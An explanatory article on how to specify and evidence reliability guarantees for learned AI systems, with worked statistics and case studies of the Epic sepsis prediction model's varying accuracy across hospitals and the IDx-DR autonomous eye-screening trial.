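# When can a client trust an AI system? Reliability guarantees and why learned systems make them hard to give

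## What clients ask for and what a guarantee must state

A reliability guarantee is a promise about how often a product will fail. Manufacturers have long given such promises for bolts, valves and railway signals, and organisations that buy artificial intelligence (AI) now want something similar. Here, the developer is the organisation that builds or supplies the AI system, and the client is the one that buys and relies on it. Many of the systems on sale are learned systems, which means a training process fits their behaviour to data, where a programmer would once have written rules. This makes guarantees much harder to give, and the way clients phrase their requests adds to the difficulty.

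Clients often ask for a single number, such as a guarantee that the system is 99% accurate. Suppose a company receives 20,000 invoices a month and uses a system that extracts ten items from each (such as supplier, date and total) and gets 99% of the items right. If errors are independent, all ten items will be right on only about 90% of invoices (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904), and roughly 1,900 invoices a month will contain a mistake. A developer who counts items can therefore correctly call the system 99% accurate, while a client who counts invoices can correctly call it 90% accurate.

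### The six parts of a guarantee

A usable guarantee states which failures count, what population of inputs it covers, the maximum failure rate, the confidence level for that rate, the period or system version it applies to, and the remedy if the rate is exceeded.

| Part | Wording for the invoice reader |
|---|---|
| Failure counted | The system passes on a wrong total or bank account number without sending the invoice to a clerk |
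| Population of inputs | All invoices from the client's suppliers in English or German, as PDFs or flat scans, excluding handwritten ones |
| Rate | At most 1 invoice in 100 |
| Confidence | 95%, from a test on a random sample of the client's own invoices |
| Period or version | Version 4.2 of the system, for twelve months |
| Remedy | The developer refunds the month's fee and pays for correcting the errors, up to an agreed cap |

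A wrong bank account number counts as a failure here, but a misspelt street name does not, and neither does an invoice that the system hands to a clerk. Engineers call handing over a case abstention. The contract needs to limit how often the system abstains, because otherwise the developer could meet the required failure rate by sending every invoice to the clerk.

People easily confuse the rate, which is how often the system fails, with the confidence, which describes the test. A system with a true failure rate above 1 in 100 would pass a test this strict at most 5% of the time.

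The version matters because developers change their products, sometimes without meaning to change the part the client cares about, so a test result for version 4.2 is weak evidence about version 4.3. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents, which are systems in which a language model uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They found that prompts and tests tend to become tied to the behavior of one model, so a newer model can break a working product. One team kept old models running beside the new ones for this reason. Engineers interviewed in early 2026 for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of agents for software engineering, also named instability after model updates among their main difficulties.

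These requirements are stricter than the everyday idea of reliability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended, which is sensible but doesn't specify anything to count. A guarantee needs a definition like the older engineering one that Pan and colleagues use, the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment.

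### Why learned systems are harder to guarantee

The maker of a steel bolt knows the loads it will bear and how it can fail, such as by shearing, fatigue or corrosion. The maker pulls sample bolts apart, measures the load at which they break, and rates the product well below that load. Success in one case also carries over to similar cases, so a bolt that holds ten tonnes will hold nine.

Rule-based software can have a specification, a written statement of what the program must do for each input. If the specification sets sales tax at 20% of the net price, a reviewer can check the code against that rule for every price, including prices that nobody tests. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe how engineers extend this idea to critical systems such as flight controls. The engineers list the hazards, derive requirements from them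 and write specifications. Then they must show that the specifications satisfy the requirements, that the code satisfies the specifications, and that any code left over does no unacceptable harm. This procedure depends on a near-complete understanding of how the system works.

That understanding lets engineers infer much more from the same amount of testing. Regulators want catastrophic failures on airliners to be rarer than about one in a billion hours of flight. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years of running time, or more than a century with 1,000 copies on test at once. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running for another n without failing. If they also had strong reasons, before the test, to think the system free of faults, they can expect about 10n more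 hours without failure.

A learned system offers few such grounds. Nobody can write a complete rule for which number on an invoice is the amount due, so the developer collects thousands of invoices labelled with the right answers. The training process then adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs match those answers. The result depends on which invoices the developer collected, and a reviewer who inspects the weights will find no rule to check. The developer can only hope, as Bloomfield and Rushby put it, that a system which works on the training examples will work on all similar ones.

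A lot depends on what "similar" means. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) review research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that a system misclassifies even though they differ only slightly from ones it classifies correctly. The reasoning that works for bolts fails here, because a correct result on one input doesn't guarantee a correct result on a nearly identical one. The researchers consider it unrealistic to demand that no such failures occur, and propose estimating the probability that the system misclassifies a random input from actual use. Their method combines tests of small regions around individual inputs with data on how often each kind of input occurs, and produces either an estimate of that probability or an upper bound on it.

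Systems built to a specification also fail, often because someone misjudged the environment in which they would run. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assumptions about the environment are among the most fault-prone parts of the engineering effort. But when the developer and the client disagree about whether such a system has failed, they can check it against the specification. With a learned system, they usually have to agree on a sample of cases and count the failures.

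### Test data and the conditions of use

Clients usually turn first to a benchmark, a fixed sample of test cases used to score systems. Benchmarks let a buyer compare products cheaply. But whoever compiled the benchmark chose the mix of cases, which may bear little resemblance to the client's work.

The operational profile is how often each kind of input occurs in the client's actual use. Suppose the invoice reader handles 99.5% of PDFs correctly but only 93% of phone photographs. It scores 99.2% on a benchmark with 5% photographs. If 40% of the invoices a client receives are photographs, the same system gets 96.9% right, and its error rate is nearly four times as high.

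Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. It comes in two forms. The inputs can change, as when the client takes over a firm whose suppliers send photographs of all their invoices. The relation between inputs and right answers can also change. After a tax reform, for example, an invoice that looks exactly like last year's may belong under a different tax code.

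One defence is to limit the promise to an operating envelope, the stated conditions under which the developer claims the system works. Engineers also call this the operational design domain, or ODD. The languages and file types in the invoice guarantee are a small operating envelope, and a handwritten invoice falls outside it.

A person or a program then has to notice when an input falls outside the guarantee. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs unlike the training data so that a person can deal with them. It may well catch a crumpled receipt in an unfamiliar script, but it is unlikely to catch invoices affected by the tax reform, because they look like the ones in the training data.

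An assurance case brings such material together in a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Its writers break one main claim into smaller ones until each is supported by a test, a measurement or an analysis. For the invoice reader, the claim about 1 invoice in 100 would depend on smaller claims about how the client drew the sample, who checked the answers and which version they tested.

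### What a run of successes is worth

The simplest way to determine the required sample size is what statisticians call the rule of three, which applies when a test produces no failures.

Let p be the unknown probability that the system fails on a given input. The chance that it gets one input right is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n independent inputs right in a row is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% confidence bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

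(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

With 300 invoices and no failures, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, which is just enough for the guarantee in the table. With 3,000 invoices and no failures, it falls to 0.1%, which a client might reasonably want for bank account numbers alone. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many checked cases.

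If the system fails once during the test, the developer needs 473 trials instead of 300 to support the 1% bound. A good score on a small test is weak evidence of reliability. A system that reads 99 out of 100 invoices correctly has a measured failure rate of 1%, but its true failure rate could be as high as 4.7% at the same level of confidence.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Trials are independent if, once the failure rate is known, the result on one invoice does not help predict the result on the next. Three hundred invoices from one supplier, all on the same template, are closer to one trial than to 300. Trials are representative if the tester draws them at random from the operational profile. Distribution shift violates this second assumption, and increasing n does not fix the problem.

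### The evidence a developer can offer

The kinds of evidence a developer can offer differ mainly in how close they come to the client's own use. A benchmark score is easy to get, but it measures performance on somebody else's inputs. A test by an outside party on unpublished cases at least removes the suspicion that the developer tuned the system to the questions. Local validation tests the system on the client's own data, before or during use, and so addresses the operational profile directly. Monitoring after purchase continues counting errors, provided that somebody checks a random sample of the outputs.

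One run per task is too few to judge an agent's reliability, because the same agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into four measurable parts: whether the agent's behaviour repeats, whether it survives small changes in the input, whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and how bad its failures are. Across 24 months of model releases up to early 2026, reliability on these measures improved very little while accuracy rose. A client who takes a higher accuracy score as proof of better reliability may therefore be wrong.

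Other evidence comes from the design. A developer can add out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, or let the system abstain in doubtful cases. Conformal prediction, which uses past labelled cases to set the threshold for abstaining, guarantees an average error rate as long as future cases resemble the past ones. For some components, engineers can prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range.

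Under a performance warranty, the developer promises to pay if measured performance falls below an agreed threshold. A developer might offer this because failures are rare or because the price already covers the payouts, so the promise doesn't show by itself that the system is reliable. But it gives the developer a strong reason to measure the failure rate, and it helps the client if the other evidence of reliability turns out to be wrong.

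Many developers have less evidence than this. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 worked without a benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. In their wider survey, 74% of those who answered the question had people check the outputs. One team working on insurance approvals learned of errors only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. Teams got their products into use mostly by restricting them, and 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Restricting an agent this way is reasonable, but it doesn't give a client a failure rate for the agent working alone.

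### What buyers report, and what regulators advise banks

Accuracy is a major concern for buyers. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations, 74% of respondents called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk, and 72% named cybersecurity. In AlphaSense's *The 2026 State of AI for Business and Finance* (2026), buyers ranked accuracy above privacy and speed, although AlphaSense sells AI tools and surveyed people already engaged with AI. Only 19% of respondents told the research firm Gartner (2025) that they had high or complete trust in their vendor's protection against hallucination, meaning generated statements that the source material does not support.

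People who build agents have similar worries. When Pan and colleagues asked them for their top priority in development, 38% chose a category covering reliability, robustness and scalability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

These figures measure concern about accuracy, which does not show that clients would pay for a guarantee. A few people do ask for one outright, such as Strauss (2026), who called in *Enterprise AI has a trust problem* for contractual guarantees on output instead of best effort. Clients may also want a guarantee because they cannot easily gather the evidence themselves. In a survey reported by Fortune (2026), a third of business buyers said their main obstacle was that they lacked the capacity to research and test new tools.

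US regulators advise banks to do that testing anyway. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They consider validating purchased models, whether by the bank's own staff or by outsiders, an important part of managing risk, even when the vendor withholds the code, data or method. They also advise banks to keep comparing a purchased model's outputs with real outcomes to check that it is still accurate, reliable and fit for its purpose. Because similar models can carry different risks at different banks, the agencies let each bank adapt its practices to its own situation.

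The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance excludes deterministic rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it, which roughly matches the distinction between specified and learned systems. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, because the agencies consider them too new and too changeable.

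For those systems, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a separate framework on 4 November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the agency's new term for AI, adopted after an executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests that banks match controls to the consequences of failure, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. The framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but it suggests monitoring for rare events that could cause material harm as well as for average performance. Monitoring for rare events requires more data. To show with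 95% confidence that a harmful error occurs in fewer than 1 payment in 10,000, a bank would need to check about 30,000 payments and find no harmful errors.

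## A sepsis warning system whose accuracy varied by hospital

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors can identify sepsis with certainty afterwards, but they often can't tell whether a patient has it while it is developing. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals have good reason to want a warning system.

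*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the Epic Sepsis Model as perhaps the most widely used machine-learning model in health care. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to a large share of US hospitals, released version 1 in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a risk score between 0 and 100 from data in a patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medication. When the score passes a threshold, the software alerts a doctor or nurse.

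Epic reported that version 1 had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on tests at three sites. Most of the other hospitals that tested the model on their own patients got much lower figures.

### What AUROC measures

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would achieve 0.5, and a perfect model 1.

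Researchers like AUROC because it does not depend on where a hospital sets its alert threshold, which makes models easy to compare. But a hospital has to choose a threshold to run the system, and the figures it most needs depend on that choice. These are the sensitivity, which is the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, and the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alerts that are correct. AUROC gives neither figure, and it doesn't reflect how rare sepsis is at the hospital or whether an alert arrives before the doctor has noticed the problem.

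### Version 1 at other hospitals

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested version 1 on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and measured an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model caught a third of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

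*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the Michigan result with two other studies. Together the three cover 922,754 patients, with repeat admissions counted separately. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, lies entirely below Epic's range. The true figure may be lower, because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results.

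For a buyer, the spread between hospitals matters more than the average. One of the three studies covered nine hospitals, where the model's AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Patel and colleagues estimate that 99.7% of the variation comes from differences between the sites and studies rather than random variation in which patients were sampled. A hospital that knew the pooled AUROC of 0.65 would therefore know little about how the model would perform on its own wards. Epic's original range has the same weakness because it came from three hospitals, which is a sample of only three for predicting performance at a fourth, however many patients they treated.

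Alerts also often came late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston. Only 7.6% of alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours, and the model caught 14.7% of cases in that window. When a patient had both an alert and sepsis during a visit, the alert came after the onset of sepsis half the time, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

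The hospitals and their patients bore the consequences of these errors. False alarms take up staff time and can lead to unnecessary tests and antibiotics, and staff who see too many begin to ignore alerts. A hospital would have struggled to hold Epic to its published AUROC range, because an AUROC doesn't set limits on missed cases or false alarms.

### Why the figures differed

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. During development, Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals and even between departments. It also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Epic had therefore built a model to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. Singh said the two groups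 had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

A 2023 study mentioned by Dutta and colleagues gives this explanation some support. It identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and measured an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, the top of Epic's range. The study took place at a different hospital, so the definition may not fully explain the difference. But the result suggests that Epic's figure could have been accurate for its own definition of sepsis and still have been of little use to Michigan.

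Another suspected fault is that version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so if the order raises the patient's score, the model gets credit for a warning that nobody needed. Researchers can check for this by discarding every score calculated after treatment began. Dutta and colleagues report that when a Michigan team did this in 2024, the AUROC of version 1 fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

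The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes the nine-hospital study, in which the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in people who are already very ill. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. A buyer could have anticipated this distribution shift, since a hospital usually knows whether it treats many cancer patients.

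### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. Epic replaced the original formula with a large collection of decision trees and trained the model using Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines suspected infection with worsening organ function. Hospitals can tune the new version on their own past patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 visits. Epic's own tests at three sites gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86.

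In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model. To compare the health systems, they found the threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
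| AUROC, one result per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that are right (PPV) | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC, every score over the whole stay | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

One hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have more false alarms if it used Michigan's threshold of 14.

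A higher AUROC also did not always mean more accurate alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they counted as missed, the model would have caught about 42% of sepsis there (0.60 × 0.70). A contract would need to specify whether they count, which is debatable because a warning can't come much before sepsis that is present almost on arrival.

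### What the alerts look like in 1,000 visits

At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 visits in the study involved sepsis. With the alert threshold at 14, the model flagged 60% of those visits and wrongly flagged 17% of the others.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 25 | 16 | 41 |
| No sepsis | 163 | 796 | 959 |
| Total | 188 | 812 | 1,000 |

Staff would receive alerts for 188 visits, of which 25 would involve sepsis, so 87% of the alerts would be false. They would also miss 16 cases if they relied on the model alone. These results are compatible with an AUROC of 0.82 because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by more than 20 to 1, so a small error rate in the larger group produces more alerts than a good detection rate in the smaller one.

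The general formula, with prevalence meaning the share of visits that involve sepsis, is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

For Michigan this gives 0.0246 / (0.0246 + 0.163), or about 13%. If sepsis occurred in 20% of visits and the other two rates stayed the same, the PPV would be 47%, and the AUROC could stay the same. At MetroHealth the model had an AUROC of 0.92 and raised false alarms in only 4% of visits without sepsis, but four in five of its alerts were still wrong.

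### Scoring a visit or scoring each prediction

The table above counts each visit once, but the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and the median patient at Michigan received 93 scores. A visit-level analysis counts sepsis as detected if the patient had a high score at any time before onset. A prediction-level analysis checks, for each score separately, whether sepsis followed within a set period.

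This choice alone changes Michigan's result considerably. The AUROC is 0.82 per visit, but per score it is 0.75 for predicting sepsis within the next 4 or 12 hours and 0.72 for predicting it at any later point in the stay. At the same threshold of 14, only 19% of the scores from patients who later developed sepsis counted as alerts. For the 12-hour period, Wong and colleagues calculate that Michigan would have to handle or silence about 35 alerts to catch one case.

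The gap was wider at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 there, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital visits. The AUROC was 0.86 per visit and 0.62 per prediction. At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, there were 6 false alerts for each true one when counted by visit, and 24 when counted by prediction.

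Tuttle and colleagues argue that the visit-level method makes the model look better than it is. For patients who developed sepsis, they followed common practice and took the highest score from the eight hours before onset, which ignores any false alarms earlier in the stay. For everyone else, they took the highest score from the whole stay, but most of these stays were too short to leave much time for a false alarm. The median was under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for patients with sepsis.

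Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after the first, to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the prediction-level AUROC fell to 0.53. They think the mute after an early false alarm often blocked a later, correct alert.

The right way to count depends on how the hospital uses the model. A hospital that uses it to put patients on a watchlist may care mainly about accuracy per visit, while one that sends each alert to a nurse's phone needs to know the accuracy per prediction. As with invoices and the items on them, the developer and the client need to agree first on which unit to count.

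### Epic's reply

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson responded to the meta-analysis by saying that the studies had mostly tested first-generation models and that the current sepsis model has built-in tuning for differences between sites. The spokesperson also said that Epic already advises customers to validate and customise models locally, and cited the study of four health systems as independent validation.

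That study supports Epic on the main point, since version 2 beat version 1 at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, so the spread between sites fell from 0.19 to 0.10 as the average rose. Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86 also matched the results much better this time. Michigan fell just below it, and the other three sites were inside or above it. Version 2 did only slightly worse when the researchers excluded scores from after clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis.

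All four systems had tuned the model, yet PPV still differed by a factor of two, so the study doesn't show that tuning has solved the problem. It also can't separate the effect of tuning from the effects of the new design and the new definition of sepsis. The untuned model's 0.86 per visit at Tufts falls in the middle of the results for the tuned ones. This suggests that tuning may account for less of the improvement than Epic's reply implies, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one hospital group that used a slightly different method.

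The four systems were also using the alerts during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders to help identify sepsis, so the alerts could have led to some of the recorded cases that the model predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis when version 2 went live at the hospitals, which had already been using alerts from version 1.

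The criticism of version 1 still matters to many hospitals. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using it, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2.

### The limits of benchmark accuracy

Some of these problems are specific to sepsis, but most would arise with any learned system that a developer sells on the basis of a test score.

An average can hide large differences between groups. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area, and found an AUROC of 0.89 using the Sepsis-3 definition. In two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and almost none of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases, the AUROC was only 0.75. Ranking a patient with pneumonia above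 one with a sprained ankle is much easier than ranking two patients with pneumonia.

The score also depends on how sepsis is defined. For the same model and patients, the AUROC was 0.85 under the definition that US public health officials use to track sepsis and 0.94 under one derived from hospital quality reporting. A developer could choose the definition that gives the highest score without stating anything false.

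Developers usually test a model on cases set aside from the same collection they used for training. Those cases come from the same hospitals, with the same equipment, staff habits and billing practices. A model that has learned patterns specific to those hospitals will do well on both sets of cases, so the test won't reveal that it relies on them.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) identifies a related problem, underspecification, as a major reason why models do worse in use than in testing. A training process is underspecified when it can produce many different models that score equally well on the test data. Suppose one sepsis model relies mostly on blood pressure and temperature, while another relies on how often nurses order tests. If nurses at the training hospital order more tests for patients whose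 blood pressure drops, both models may have an AUROC of 0.85. At a hospital that orders the same tests for everyone, the model that relies on test orders will fail. The developer can't use the test score to choose between the models, and chance events in training may determine which one the client receives.

It might seem that developers could solve this by measuring reliability more directly. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, funded a Stanford team to examine that idea. The team evaluated more than 500 image-recognition models on five measures:

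- accuracy on images like those in the training data
- accuracy on slightly different images
- the ability to flag very different images
- whether the model's stated confidence matched its results
- resistance to deliberate tampering

Most changes to the training process improved only one of these. For example, adding edited copies of the training images helped with slightly different images but didn't clearly improve the model's ability to flag very different ones. Starting from a model already trained on a large general collection of images improved the measures broadly, but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar images. So a client who hears that a model is "more robust" should ask which measure improved and not assume that the others did.

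Even a real improvement in a model may not help the hospital that uses it. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) used Epic sepsis scores from 85,160 patient visits at eight New York hospitals and found that an algorithm with a higher AUROC can produce a less effective warning system when staff time is limited. AUROC measures how well the algorithm ranks patients across the whole list, but a team that can check only 20 patients a day needs the top 20 to be right and gains nothing from better ordering further down.

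### A model that travelled well

Some models do keep their accuracy at new hospitals. Duke University developed Sepsis Watch from 2014 and 2015 patient records and has used it in patient care since November 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

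The thresholds transferred too. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, an earlier version of the study, reports that a single threshold caught between 82% and 91% of cases at all four departments. This is much steadier than the result for Epic's version 2, where the threshold for a fixed sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37.

The comparison isn't quite fair to Epic, though. Summa's four departments belong to one organisation, while the Epic study covered four separate ones. The Sepsis Watch test also looked only at the first 36 hours of visits that began in an emergency department, when sepsis is easier to predict than later in a hospital stay. Several of the researchers work at Duke. They tested the system on past records, so nobody at Summa was acting on the alerts.

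False alarms also remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 16% to 24% of alerts were correct, similar to the results for Epic's version 2. The department with the best AUROC, 0.960, had the lowest share of correct alerts, because only about 1% of its patients had sepsis. Sepsis Watch shows that a ranking can carry over from one health system to another, but Summa could not have known this before the test.

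### Local validation

Wong, Patel, Dutta, Valan and their colleagues all favour testing such systems locally. The hospital first runs the model without showing its scores to anyone. This protects patients from an untested system and prevents alerts from influencing the diagnoses that the hospital will use to judge the model. Mass General Brigham did this for nearly six months.

The hospital then decides what counts as sepsis and how early a warning has to come to be useful. It compares the scores with what happened to the patients, leaving out scores from after treatment began. It repeats the analysis for important groups, such as patients in intensive care. Finally, it picks a threshold based on how many alerts its staff can handle and how many missed cases it can accept.

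The size of the test depends on the number of sepsis cases in it, since patients without sepsis reveal nothing about sensitivity. For a measured sensitivity s based on n cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

If the model catches 60 of 100 sepsis cases, the margin of error is nearly 10 percentage points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. With 400 cases, the margin falls to about 5 points. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, collecting 400 cases would take nearly 10,000 visits, or about five weeks of patients. MetroHealth would need more than 22,000 visits. A hospital that wanted the same precision for intensive care alone would need 400 cases from intensive care.

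The result applies to one version of the model, one threshold and the patients of that period. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to budget for continued monitoring, because accuracy can drift as patients and practices change. Monitoring becomes harder once the alerts start to affect what doctors do.

Local validation also can't show that the alerts help patients. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that the Epic model improved outcomes. It identified sepsis patients from billing codes and found that their odds of death were 44% lower after a hospital introduced the alerts than before. If staff had become more aware of sepsis and recorded milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if the alerts had prevented no deaths.

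## An eye-screening system whose maker accepts liability

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors can usually prevent blindness if they find this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, early enough. But the early stages often cause no symptoms, and fewer than half of US patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend.

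IDx-DR is a learned system that does the screening in a primary-care clinic. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software reports within minutes whether the patient needs to see a specialist. No doctor reads the images. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that it allowed to diagnose patients on its own. The developer, IDx, has since renamed itself Digital Diagnostics and the product LumineticsCore.

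IDx made a much narrower claim about its system than Epic did when it published an AUROC range for its sepsis model. IDx tested that claim in a trial designed for it, and says it accepts medical liability for the system's results.

### A narrow intended use

The intended use of a medical device is the developer's statement of what the device does and for whom, and the FDA judges whether the evidence supports that statement. The FDA's decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), limits the system to adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and requires the Topcon NW400 camera. The labelling adds that patients should be stable and have no visual symptoms. These limits form an operating envelope, and clinic staff can check most of it from the patient's record.

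The system detects "more than mild" retinopathy, defined as a grade of 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or swelling in the central part of the retina, in at least one eye. US ophthalmologists' guidelines recommend yearly check-ups for people without it and an evaluation for possible treatment for people with it, so the system's answer corresponds to a decision a clinic has to make anyway.

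The operator takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks their focus, colour, exposure and field of view, and prompts the operator to retake them if they are inadequate. After three failed attempts, the operator gives the patient eye drops that widen the pupils and tries up to three more times. If the images are good enough, a second algorithm checks them for signs of disease such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and reports whether it detected more than mild retinopathy.

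If the images still aren't good enough, the system gives no diagnosis. In its warnings, the FDA tells the clinic to send such a patient to an eye specialist, because a cataract or serious retinal disease may be causing the poor images. This is a form of abstention, but it has no statistical guarantee about errors in the diagnoses the system does give.

### The 2018 trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR at ten US primary-care sites, which enrolled 900 patients between January and July 2017. Existing clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training.

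After the system finished, a specialist photographer took images that covered more than twice as much of the retina, and a scan that measures the retina's thickness. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without seeing the system's output, and the majority decided the grade. The system therefore had to match a diagnosis based on better images than its own.

IDx paid for the trial, and its founder, Michael Abràmoff, led it. To guard against bias, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and kept the results and images from IDx until the data were final. The researchers had also discussed the endpoints, the measurements that decide whether a trial succeeds, with the FDA before agreeing on them. IDx therefore could not look at the results and then choose the definition of disease or alert threshold that made its system look best.

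| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity: share of patients without the disease whom the system clears | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% |
| Patients with a usable result | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% | 80% (usability target) |

The first two results are statistically adjusted. Partway through the study, the researchers began recruiting people with high blood sugar to find enough cases of retinopathy, and they corrected the specificity for this. The raw counts give similar results. The system detected 173 of 198 patients with the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of 621 without it (89.5%).

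The trial did not show that the system's true sensitivity is at least 85%. The measured sensitivity was above that threshold, but its confidence interval extends down to 81.8%. In the formal statistical test, the results comfortably ruled out a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%. Based on the trial, a client could ask IDx to guarantee that the system misses at most about 18% of patients with the disease, but not at most 13%.

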